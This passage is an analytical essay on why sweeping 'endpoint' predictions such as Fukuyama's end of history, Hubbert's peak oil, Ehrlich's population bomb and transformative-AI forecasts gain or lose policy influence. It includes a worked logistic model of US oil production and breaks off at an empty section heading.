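# Why sweeping predictions about history's endpoint gain and lose influence on policy, and what AI forecasters can learn

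## The four claims, and how to tell whether a prediction influenced policy

An endpoint claim is a prediction that a long historical process is about to reach a final state or a decisive break. For example, the German philosopher Hegel saw Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 as the end of history, Karl Marx expected history to end with communism, and the English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population must always outgrow the food supply. Governments have acted on some endpoint claims but not on others.

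Three of the four claims became famous in the second half of the twentieth century: that liberal democracy was the final form of government, that oil production was about to peak, and that population growth would bring mass famine. The fourth is that AI will be transformative, meaning that it will change society roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. We don't yet know whether it will come true.

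### What the four claims predicted

Francis Fukuyama was deputy director of policy planning at the US State Department when *The National Interest*, a Washington journal, published his essay *The End of History?* in the summer of 1989. Fukuyama (1989) suggested that liberal democracy was the final form of human government, because no rival ideology with worldwide appeal remained. He gave no date, saying only that liberal ideals would govern the material world "in the long run", and he doubted that Russia or China would become liberal societies in the foreseeable future.

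M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented his forecast to the oil industry at an American Petroleum Institute meeting in San Antonio in March 1956. His paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), gave rise to the idea of "peak oil". He predicted that US production would peak in 1965 if the country's recoverable oil came to 150 billion barrels, and in 1970 if it came to 200 billion (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). According to the maritime news site MarineLink, he also argued that the decline of oil and gas would make nuclear energy essential. In 1998, Campbell and Laherrère predicted that world production would peak shortly after 2000 and then fall for good.

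The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne. He expected vast famines between 1970 and 1985, with hundreds of millions of deaths, in a passage reproduced in a hostile obituary, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). The book advocated population control, according to Stanford's notice, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Ehrlich also co-founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth in 1968, as Nater (2026) recalls in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*.

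The AI claim is a family of forecasts with no single founding text. Writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it.

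The best-known recent forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario published that April. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally given as a spread of probabilities over years. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The year in the title was the forecasters' mode, and their medians were somewhat later.

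| Claim | Date given | Remedy proposed | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of history (1989) | None | None | Readers of a Washington political journal |
| Peak oil (1956, 1998) | US peak 1965–1970; world peak shortly after 2000 | Nuclear energy (Hubbert) | The oil industry |
| Population bomb (1968) | Famines between 1970 and 1985 | Population control | The general public |
| Transformative AI (*AI 2027*, 2025) | 2027 as the most likely year | None in 2025; a pause or slower pace, and an international agreement, by November 2026 | General readers and AI specialists |

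The remedy in the last row came late. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues described their scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". By November 2026 they had changed their minds about keeping forecasts separate from advice, or at least about the urgency. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and it called for an industry-wide pause.

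Fukuyama's claim differs from the other three in the table because it sets no date and proposes no remedy. It therefore cannot miss a deadline, and it gives officials nothing to enact.

### Framing, falsification and capture

Framing is what a claim stresses and how its author, or somebody else, sums it up, including the title, the date and the implied remedy. Authors often lose control of it. Many people remember Hubbert for saying the country was running out of oil, but he never used that phrase, which the press coined, according to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*. Framing also affects which public worries reach officials. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only where people were discussing the economy. Discussion of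 AI ethics had no such effect.

A claim is falsified when we observe something it ruled out or made unlikely. Ehrlich's forecast is easy to test because he named the years and the scale of the deaths. Fukuyama's is much harder to test because he required only that countries stop claiming to represent a higher form of society than liberal democracy. A coup or a war therefore does not count against his forecast, but a new ideology with worldwide appeal would. Probabilities also make testing harder. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, that will be consistent with Karnofsky's 10% forecast but would count strongly against a forecast of 95%.

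A prediction can also fail because people acted on it, which makes it a self-defeating warning. To an outside observer, it looks just like a false alarm. The difference matters because false alarms may produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to later warnings.

Elite adoption occurs when officials, funders, companies or other influential groups take up a claim. It becomes elite capture when they change the claim or its remedy to serve their own interests. An analyst can tell the two apart by comparing the original claim with the version in official use and checking whether the dates, scope or proposed action changed to suit the adopters. For example, a ministry adopts a famine forecast if it accepts the forecast and pays for the contraception that the forecaster recommended. It captures the forecast if it drops the predicted date once that date has passed, keeps warning of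 famine, and uses the warning to defend a programme it wanted anyway.

The test has limits. People can honestly revise a forecast when the evidence changes, so a changed date doesn't show capture unless we also know who gained from the change and whether new evidence justified it. A claim may also suit its adopters unchanged. A company that repeats a short AI timeline word for word to help raise money is acting from self-interest, but it has not captured the claim in this sense. Signé describes a stronger form of corporate influence, drawing on work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". In their account, these companies push some issues forward at the expense of others, present their own platforms as the solution, and spend on lobbying and research to win support. Shaping the remedy to favour one's own product counts as capture.

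### Attention, adoption and persistence

Policy traction is influence on government, and it comes in three degrees. The lowest is attention, which means that officials read the claim, cite it or hold hearings on it. The end-of-history claim got attention within weeks. The *Washington Post* ran an adaptation of *The End of History?* on 30 July 1989, with a disclaimer that the views were not those of the US government. On 4 September Charles Powell, an aide to the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, sent her the essay with a note recommending it. By December, when Education Week (1989) profiled him, Fukuyama was at the State Department, waiting for the heavy publicity to subside. This is good evidence that important people noticed the claim, but it doesn't show that any of them did anything differently.

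A forecaster can also have the full attention of the responsible agency and still lose the argument there. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes how Hubbert's forecasts brought him into years of conflict with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, who became its director in 1971. That conflict was already years old when Hubbert testified before a House subcommittee on 6 June 1974, a hearing listed in Resilience's *M. King Hubbert*.

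Adoption means the claim or its remedy enters law or spending. Signé defines successful adoption as selecting one idea from competing alternatives and formally enacting it as public policy. The evidence is a statute, a regulation or a budget line. The budget line is usually the strongest evidence, because a legislature can pass a law and then underfund it.

Persistence is survival after the first enthusiasm. It shows in a programme that outlives the government that began it, and the best sign is renewal by the opposing party. Signé cites Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly", which helps explain persistence. A policy monopoly is a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets access to the decisions. An agency responsible for a problem has staff, routines and a standing definition of what is wrong, and all of these can stay in place after the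 evidence has changed. Persistence is therefore a measure of influence only, not a reason to believe the claim.

### Policy windows

The standard account of how an idea gets from attention to adoption comes from political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on the US federal government. He described three more or less independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to regard some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when an event or political change makes new policy possible and someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) says they work by connecting a solution they already favour to a problem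 now in view. The solution may have to be ready beforehand, because attention often moves to the next problem before anyone can design a response from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close unused.

Hubbert's career fits this fairly well. His 1974 testimony came eighteen years after his forecast and within a year of the Arab oil embargo, which had done far more than any production curve to make Congress treat energy as a problem. But Signé cites Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not open windows automatically, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Later researchers split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal needs enough party support and has to avoid vetoes. An endpoint claim can therefore reach the agenda without becoming policy.

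Researchers have applied Kingdon's scheme very widely, and DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that many of them do so loosely, without defining or measuring its parts. The complaint is fair, because it is too easy to look back at any successful policy and find a policy window. The scheme is useful when it also explains failures, such as a well-known warning that came with no usable proposal.

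### Why influence is hard to attribute

Suppose a government funds a birth-control programme two years after a best-selling book calls for one. The book may have caused the programme. Officials may have already decided on the programme and used the book to justify it. Or both may share an earlier cause, such as a generation of experts who had been worrying about population since the war.

All of these are possible for *The Population Bomb*. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. The geographer Desrochers, on a free-market blog, points out that the book drew little attention at first and was only the latest of many similar warnings, which makes it harder to attribute policies to this one. According to the *Washington Examiner*'s obituary, politicians responded at once, and Senator Joseph Tydings of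 Maryland offered praise the day after the *Washington Post* reprinted an early version of the argument in March 1968. This is striking evidence that the argument got attention, but weak evidence that it influenced policy, because a senator who responded that quickly had probably already been thinking about population.

Thatcher's case is similar. She had opposed communism throughout her career, so an essay announcing its defeat could please her without changing her mind. In the 1970s, governments faced an oil embargo and a leap in prices, which alone would have made alternatives to oil attractive to people who had never heard of Hubbert. That makes it hard to tell whether, as Deming holds, a false belief in coming scarcity led to a misallocation of resources.

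The easiest check is timing. If a bill was drafted before the book appeared, the book did not cause it. Private drafts and minutes are better evidence than speeches, because politicians quote books in public for effect. Sometimes a detail found in one claim and nowhere else, such as a target year or an unusual remedy, links a policy to that claim. The best evidence would be a comparison with a country in the same circumstances where few officials had encountered the claim, but such a country is seldom available.

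Fukuyama's essay gives a reason to expect the search to find little. He thought that ideas drive events, and he cited John Maynard Keynes's remark that men of affairs usually take their views from defunct economists. If Keynes was right, the deepest influence is the hardest to document, because officials no longer know where their ideas came from.

The three older claims are also on the list because they became famous, and endpoint claims that nobody noticed are missing. This limits what the three can show as a reference class for AI forecasts, a set of past cases used to estimate a new one's chances, even though they are an obvious choice. They can help to explain what happens to a claim once it has an audience, but not how likely a claim is to find one.

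### Accuracy and influence can come apart

A prediction's influence on policy need not depend on its accuracy. US oil production peaked in 1970, at the late end of Hubbert's range, and stayed below that peak until 2018. For most of that time his prediction looked correct, yet peak oil barely shaped policy. Deming complains that the critics who had correctly judged oil to be abundant fell into obscurity all the same. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not come on the scale or in the years he gave, but population warnings continued to shape policy for decades.

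Recent AI forecasts show that a forecaster's reputation can be a poor guide to accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated that progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. An official who had sensibly trusted the superforecasters over executives with something to sell would have ended up with the less accurate forecast.

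Endpoint claims therefore do not all gain influence and then lose it. The end of history drew attention quickly and then lost its standing. Peak oil drew attention on and off for half a century but never gained much adoption. The population warning kept its influence too long, past the dates by which its author had said the famines would come.

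## How a slogan replaced an argument: the end of history

Most people who had heard of the end-of-history claim knew only the title. The argument behind it was stranger and much more limited than the title suggests.

### What the essay argued

Fukuyama's essay starts from Hegel's premise that people act on beliefs they already have about how to live, so a contest between ideologies underlies wars and economic change. He borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When employers raised the piece rate, peasants in many traditional communities worked less, because they could earn their usual two and a half marks sooner and valued the free time. Fukuyama explained the Chinese and Soviet reforms of the 1980s in the same way. The defects of socialist economies had been obvious for thirty or forty years, he argued, so the leaders must have changed their minds. He didn't defend Hegel's philosophy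 in depth, and admitted that he had "neither the space nor, frankly, the ability" to do so.

His next step came from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève agreed with Hegel that history had ended at Jena. He meant that nobody could improve on the principles of the French Revolution, although much work remained to apply them, such as abolishing slavery and giving workers and women the vote. On this view, even the two world wars only spread those principles to new places.

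Kojève thought a struggle for recognition drove history, as Fukuyama explained in a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. People want others to acknowledge their dignity, and some will die for it. A master who conquers a slave gets no satisfaction, because the only person recognising him is someone he considers less than human, and the slave gets no recognition at all. Equal rights end the struggle because all citizens then recognise one another.

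Fukuyama then asked whether human life still contained any "contradiction" that liberalism could not resolve and some other system could. Fascism had destroyed itself in the Second World War, and communism was losing its believers. *Did History End?* (Mueller, 2014) recounts that Fukuyama also considered nationalism and fundamentalist religion, and thought neither likely to prevail. In the 1992 book that grew out of the essay, he granted that Islam was a coherent ideology with potentially universal appeal, but thought it had no resonance for young people in Berlin, Tokyo or Moscow (the passage appears in the course reader *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*).

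Fukuyama announced a victory of ideas, which he called incomplete in the material world. He expected events to keep filling the yearly summaries in *Foreign Affairs*. In his last paragraph, he predicted that the end of history would be "a very sad time" of economic calculation and technical problem-solving, and wondered whether centuries of boredom might restart history.

### From a question to a slogan

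Fukuyama first used the phrase conditionally. *On the road to Utopia?* (Keane, 1999) recounts that in 1988 he read a speech in which Mikhail Gorbachev equated socialism with competition, and telephoned a friend to say that if this was true, "we've reached the end of history". The title of his essay posed the phrase as a question. The World's *How history's first draft got it wrong* (2017) points out that the question mark was gone by 1992, when the book appeared as *The End of History and the Last Man*.

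Fukuyama still takes the question mark seriously. He told Mounk that he didn't know in 1989 whether some alternative would prove superior, and still doesn't. He also explained that by "end" he meant a goal or direction, and by "history" roughly what people now call modernisation or development. In that sense, the title is a question about where development is heading. Hardly anyone could have guessed this from the cover, so he is partly to blame for the misreading.

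The crudest misreading of the book was that it predicted nothing much would happen any more. Critics mocked it for this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Taipei Times (2011), whose interviewer called the book "much quoted without being much read".

Charles Powell misread Fukuyama more subtly in his note to Thatcher, even though he had the text in front of him. Most of the note is a fair summary, but Powell reported Fukuyama as concluding that "the whole world is now moving more or less rapidly" towards liberal democratic ideas, when Fukuyama had said only "in the long run". Powell also told Thatcher that the remark about boredom was rather facetious and not essential to the argument. Fukuyama has been sending critics back to that remark ever since. Moyn (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man*, counted about half a dozen complaints in Fukuyama's new memoir, *In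 the Realm of the Last Man*, that people who invoked him had never read the final passages.

Powell wrote two months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the crowds there could not have influenced him. He had some excuse, because the most quoted sentence in Fukuyama's essay refers to "the universalization of Western liberal democracy", which sounds like a process already under way.

By the mid-1990s the phrase had also come to stand for American power. The Lowy Institute's *The End of History, a generation on* (2017) describes a model of world order that grew up around it, in which no country could challenge the United States and the other major powers accepted its lead. Fukuyama had generally distinguished liberal democracy from the American version of it, but readers found it hard to do the same.

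### What would count against the thesis

The slogan combines two claims, that no better system will win general acceptance and that democracies will keep spreading. The first could be true and the second false, as in a world full of dictators who have no doctrine to offer.

Fukuyama allowed for this in his 1992 book. He wrote that if Peru or the Philippines relapsed into authoritarianism, democracy would probably yield to some colonel or bureaucrat who claimed to speak in the name of the people. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, shut down its congress that April.

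The statistics usually cited measure the spread of democracy. Mueller's come from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. Electoral democracies rose from 41% of countries in 1989 to 61% in 2012, while the share that met the higher standard of "free" rose from 37% to 46%. The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* lists about 35 electoral democracies in 1974, 69 in 1989 and around 110 by early 2025.

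But that last number is lower than it was in the mid-2000s, and Freedom House recorded 2023 as the eighteenth year in a row of declining global freedom. V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries separately, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in the autocracies. A forecast of steady spread would have looked accurate for about fifteen years, but not for most of the time since.

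Whether liberal democracy has a serious rival depends on how the governments that abandon it justify themselves and whether people elsewhere want to copy them, which none of these counts measure. Viktor Orbán ruled Hungary in the name of its voters until they voted him out in 2026. That fits Fukuyama's view, because Orbán never claimed a source of authority other than the people.

China is a much harder case. Fukuyama told Mounk that he would admit he was wrong if, in another fifty years or perhaps a generation, the United States had decayed into "messy anarchy" and China was still a world leader. This is a real test, though he doesn't expect to live to see the result. He doubts that outcome, partly because he thinks the Chinese system depends on a culture that most countries don't share.

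He also accepts that liberal democracy could fail through its own contradictions, even without a rival, and he called this "the real counterargument" to what he wrote. But he separates intrinsic problems, which arise from the very idea of liberalism, from extrinsic ones such as a pandemic or an invasion, and only the intrinsic ones count against his thesis. By his count, there are seven competing theories of why liberalism is in crisis, so a defender can usually avoid this test by choosing a theory that makes the problem extrinsic.

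In 2026 he loosened the thesis further, suggesting to Prospect that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which countries experiment with illiberal rule, learn how bad it is and return to liberal democracy. He was still predicting a revival that November in an interview with Shikha Dalmia (2026), *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*. He may be right about the cycle, but if it includes retreats, no retreat can count against the thesis until it has lasted longer than anyone is willing to wait. The defender of the thesis in The New Republic concedes that critics could fairly call such claims unfalsifiable.

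Fukuyama has given up one testable part of his thesis. In 2002 he described the correlation between economic development and democracy as one of the few generally accepted "laws" of political science. He now says that modernisation theory, the idea that richer and better-educated societies come to want liberal democracy, has "simply been disproven", because China acquired a large middle class that shows no great demand for opening up the system. He had added this theory after his 1989 essay, which did not need it and expressly rejected the view that liberal economics inevitably produces liberal politics.

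The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* reports that Fukuyama had already announced an error in 1999, one his critics had not suggested. He said that science had not ended, and that biotechnology might one day alter human nature, on which his whole argument depended.

### What officials did with it

Fukuyama appears less in the official documents than his fame would suggest. In September 1993, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, made the administration's first broad attempt at a post-Cold War foreign policy. He proposed replacing the containment of the Soviet Union with the "enlargement" of the group of market democracies. Lake (1993), in *From Containment to Enlargement*, rejected Fukuyama's phrase, saying the world had reached "neither the end of history nor a clash of civilizations". He agreed with Fukuyama that democracy and markets were more widely accepted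 than ever, but he thought their advance needed help. He wanted to give that help mostly without soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Downplayed in U.S. Role Overseas* (1993).

Clinton's case for trade with China in 2000 doesn't cite Fukuyama, though it rests on an assumption they shared. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* presents Clinton's speech of 8 March as the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would, over time, bring political liberalisation. American social scientists already believed this idea, known as modernisation theory, by the 1960s, so Clinton didn't need to get it from Fukuyama.

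Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, began by thanking the school's dean, Paul Wolfowitz, who had hired Fukuyama into the Reagan administration in 1981. Washington's policy circles are small, so this connection shows little. Clinton was more cautious than people now remember. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years, and answered, "Of course we don't."

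The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 comes closest to echoing Fukuyama. In his introduction, George W. Bush wrote that the twentieth century's struggle between liberty and totalitarianism had left "a single sustainable model for national success". This is close to Fukuyama's premise that liberal democracy's rivals were exhausted, though Bush did not name him and stated as fact what the title of the 1989 essay, "The End of History?", had posed as a question. The strategy also endorsed pre-emptive action against emerging threats, which has no counterpart in the essay.

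Journalists have linked the thesis to the Iraq war more confidently than these documents support. According to the NZ Herald, the thesis "helped embolden the hawks" by making them feel that history was on their side. Jacob Heilbrunn, who joined the staff of *The National Interest* in the summer of 1989, writes in Washington Monthly that Fukuyama did more than anyone else to lay the intellectual foundation for the younger neoconservatives, the hawkish group that championed the invasion.

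Heilbrunn was well placed to see this, and he may be right. Still, the government's official case rested mainly on weapons of mass destruction. Bush argued in February 2003 that a free Iraq would inspire its neighbours, which assumes that people everywhere want roughly the same kind of government, but he didn't credit the idea to Fukuyama. Nobody has documented whether the hawks relied on the essay. If they did, they captured it by attaching a remedy that Fukuyama had never proposed and using it to justify a war that some of them had wanted for years.

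### Fukuyama's break with the war's advocates

Fukuyama belonged to this circle. He signed a public letter calling for the removal of Saddam Hussein, which he told Prospect he did "rather casually", and he didn't object when the invasion began. He broke with the circle in February 2004, after a dinner in Washington where Vice President Dick Cheney presented an award to Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who wanted the United States to use its unmatched power to extend the liberal order. The speeches prompted Fukuyama to write a critique, which later became the book *America at the Crossroads*.

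His main objection was that the neoconservatives, who had always attacked American anti-poverty programmes as utopian social engineering, now proposed to engineer a whole society abroad. He accused Krauthammer of overestimating both the threat to the United States and America's ability to control what followed from using force. "Possibility is not likelihood", he wrote. Iraqis might well be capable of democracy, but somebody would still have to build the courts, the civil service and the political habits, and an army can't do that quickly. He complained that some neoconservatives saw where modernisation was heading and assumed that getting there would be easy, a mistake Powell had made in a milder form in 1989.

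Fukuyama says he knew in 2003 that invading Iraq would probably have huge unintended consequences, but stayed silent because of a "mental block" about contradicting old friends in public. Moyn thinks Fukuyama downplays in his memoir how far he supported the war. Either way, having written the thesis didn't stop him from going along with the invasion.

### The defence and the criticism

Mueller, a political scientist, judged in 2014 that Fukuyama "seems to have had it fundamentally right". After the financial crisis of 2007, governments made small changes to capitalism, but nobody influential proposed abandoning it, whereas many had in the 1930s. Nationalism also looked like a weaker rival than people had feared. In Yugoslavia, much of the army had refused to fight, and small bands of criminals and thugs did a large part of the killing.

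Democracy had also reached countries that supposedly weren't ready for it. In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington had concluded that more democracies would emerge only through very substantial economic growth or through force. Neither came, but democracy spread anyway. Mueller argues that it caught on as an idea, as elites in one country after another decided that it was how things ought to be done. This explains why the change was so fast, but it also means that the idea could go out of fashion again. Some of his evidence looks weaker now. He noted in 2014 that extremist parties had gained few votes in Europe, but in 2026 Fukuyama told Prospect that the hard-right AfD might come to power in one or two German states.

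The New Republic's reassessment of Fukuyama, published in the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, compares his predictions with those of his rivals. Prominent scholars predicted in the early 1990s that the end of the Cold War would bring more turmoil between the great powers, but wars between states were rare for the next three decades. The article calls China's market authoritarianism "a direct rebuttal to Fukuyama's optimism", but finds no undemocratic model with worldwide appeal.

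The critics mostly attack the belief in an American-led liberal order rather than Fukuyama's argument. A Lowy Institute essayist argued in 2017 that Fukuyama's focus on ideology had distracted governments from the shift of economic weight to China and the persistence of nationalism. Officials in Washington and Canberra had built careers on the assumption that the United States would lead an unchallenged liberal order, and they kept assuming it after the facts had changed. In *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018), Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, similarly blamed a run of American failures on "liberal hegemony", the attempt by both parties to use American power to spread liberal institutions.

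Mueller could accept much of this. He advises governments not to push a trend that already favors them, because pushing is costly and can backfire. He starts from Fukuyama's premise and reaches the opposite conclusion to the Iraq hawks. He does disagree with the Lowy essayist about nationalism, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has made the essayist look like the better judge of it.

The charge that the phrase itself shaped policy is harder to accept. The Lowy essay cites no document showing that it did, and Lake had rejected the phrase by name. Officials whose side had just won the Cold War would probably have believed in American primacy even if Fukuyama had written nothing.

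### What the phrase gained and cost

Fukuyama said 24 years later that the title worked because announcing the end of something tells people that a big transition is under way and "gives you that aha moment". Mueller lists books and articles since 1989 that have declared the end of nature, poverty, men and courtship, among other things. Heilbrunn remembers delivering extra copies of the journal to a Washington newsstand whose owner told him it was outselling the pornography. The title was only part of the reason for this success, since communism was visibly falling apart that summer and people wanted somebody to explain it.

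Lake's "enlargement" "did not catch on as a buzzword", according to The Moscow Times, but it became the basis for the Partnership for Peace, a NATO programme for cooperation with former communist countries. Lake's term was much duller than Fukuyama's, but Lake held a senior post in the White House and Fukuyama had offered no proposal.

The drawback was that people judged Fukuyama by the title. Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026) says he has spent 37 years answering for four words. A forecast for a specific year can be proved wrong only once, but Fukuyama's named no year, so critics could declare him refuted again after each new war or coup. His corrections made little difference because the title was easier to remember. In 2014, for example, he conceded that he had misjudged how hard it is to build a democratic government that works.

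The lack of a date also helps his admirers, who can return to the text and find things it got right. Matt McManus argues in Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama Is Welcoming History Back* (2026) that the book was prescient about the origins of right-wing populism. Fukuyama also feels vindicated, because he worried early on that boredom and the desire to dominate would turn people against liberal democracy. But he told Mounk that when he wrote the book, he would not have thought the United States capable of the political choices it has since made.

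## How a dated forecast failed: peak oil

Hubbert gave dates and showed the arithmetic behind them, so people could check his forecast in a way that nobody could check Fukuyama's.

### How the model works

Hubbert reasoned from two facts about any fuel that nature does not replace. First, production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. Second, the area under a graph of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced, which cannot exceed what was in the ground. A forecaster who knows the total and the amount already produced therefore knows how much area is left. On Hubbert's graph for the United States, each grid rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. A total of 150 billion barrels would fill six rectangles, and the country had already filled a little more than two. Production was still rising, so the peak lay ahead, but it could not be far off if the remaining area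 also had to cover a long decline.

In 1956 Hubbert drew the rest of the curve by hand. Much later, according to Deming, he based it on the logistic equation, which a Belgian demographer had devised for populations. Let Q be the oil produced so far, U the total that will ever be recovered, and k the growth rate at the very beginning. Yearly output P is then

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows by roughly k a year. US crude production grew this way from 1880 to 1930, at 7.9% a year, doubling every 8.7 years. Hubbert pointed out that ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would mean about 100 billion barrels a year, which no finite resource could supply for long. Anyone who extends an exponential trend, in oil or in AI, has to ask what will eventually stop it. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero and output falls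 with it. Output peaks at kU/4 when Q = U/2, meaning half the oil is gone, and the decline mirrors the rise.

Hubbert's paper gives US cumulative production (Q) as 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, including 2.42 billion in 1955. If total recoverable oil (U) is 150 billion barrels, the logistic growth rate k is 2.42/(52.5 × (1 − 52.5/150)), or about 7.1% a year. Q then reaches half of U after ln((U − Q)/Q)/k = ln(97.5/52.5)/0.071 = 8.7 years, which puts the peak in late 1964. If U is 200 billion, the same steps give a growth rate of about 6.3% and a peak in 1972. Hubbert's hand-drawn curves peaked at about 1965 and 1970.

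A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years on Hubbert's drawing and by about eight in the equation. The extra 50 billion barrels, which Hubbert compared to eight East Texas oilfields, moves the halfway point by only 25 billion, and a country producing 2.4 billion barrels a year and rising would produce that quickly. By 1955, the United States had taken 80 years to produce the first half of its oil to date and 16 years to produce the second half.

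Other people thought the total was far larger. In 1956 the Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable. In 1962 McKelvey, Hubbert's opponent at the US Geological Survey, called an estimate of 590 billion conservative, in a letter quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. Here is what the equation gives for each total, starting from the same 1955 figures:

| Total recoverable US oil (billion barrels) | Origin of the figure | Peak year | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) |
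|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert's main estimate | 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | Hubbert's higher case | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 | Department of the Interior | 1984 | 4.2 |
| 590 | Estimate McKelvey called conservative | 2002 | 7.5 |

An error in U of the size Hubbert allowed for therefore barely changes the date, but one of the size his opponents had in mind changes it a great deal.

### The two assumptions that carry the forecast

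The forecast assumes a fixed U, the total amount of recoverable oil, and a single cycle of growth and decline. The amount of oil underground is fixed, but how much people can recover depends on technique and price, which the equation leaves out. Hubbert noted that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil in the rock. If so, recovering half would have raised U by 50% without any new discoveries. He expected recovery to improve, but thought that gains in the next 10 or 15 years would not move the peak much and that better methods would mainly slow the decline afterwards.

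Hubbert had also just seen how quickly such totals could change, which made them a weak basis for a date. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels in studies published from 1948 onwards. By 1956 companies had proved reserves larger than that, and Hubbert more than doubled the figure to 375 billion, which he called only a rough order of magnitude.

Hubbert's evidence for a single cycle was also mixed. Oil production in Ohio had three maxima in the 1890s and then declined slowly, which largely fit his model. In Illinois, however, output rose after 1905, declined for 25 years, and then reached a second, much higher peak in 1940, because the seismograph had let geologists look beneath the glacial debris that covers the state. Hubbert even expected a third cycle there. Although he wrote that production passes through "one or several maxima", he drew only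 one for the whole country.

This choice is defensible when surprises are local, because the booms and slumps of individual fields partly cancel out in a national total. But that reasoning fails if somebody invents a technique that opens up many fields at once.

### What happened to output

US production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, reaching 10 million barrels a day that November. Hubbert's higher curve had peaked at 3 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, so the actual peak was about a sixth above his forecast. His reputation rests on this higher curve, but he had argued for total US production of 150 billion barrels, and the curve based on that total missed both the date and the height of the peak.

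Output then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. In 1990, the year after Hubbert died, the US National Academy of Sciences called his theory a "mathematical proof" in a tribute. From 2009, producers used horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to get oil out of shale and other rock that had been too dense to exploit. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018, at 4.0 billion barrels. It reached 4.5 billion in 2019, and Deming calculates that this was more than 13 times the amount on Hubbert's main curve. Blum (2026) reports in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* that by November 2026 the country was producing more than 14 million barrels a day, another record. That is about 5.1 billion barrels a year.

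The forecasts for the whole world did worse, because they got even the peak wrong. Hubbert expected it around 2000, assuming that the world would produce 1,250 billion barrels in total. Campbell and Laherrère also used a single bell-shaped curve, and predicted a peak shortly after 2000. But world crude production rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, or about 93 million barrels a day.

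Supply did fall sharply in 2026, but the cause was the war with Iran, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The world lost 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil in under nine months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. That is roughly 10 million barrels a day. The loss is poor evidence about how much oil is left, since most of those barrels are still in the ground.

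### Was the model flawed from the start?

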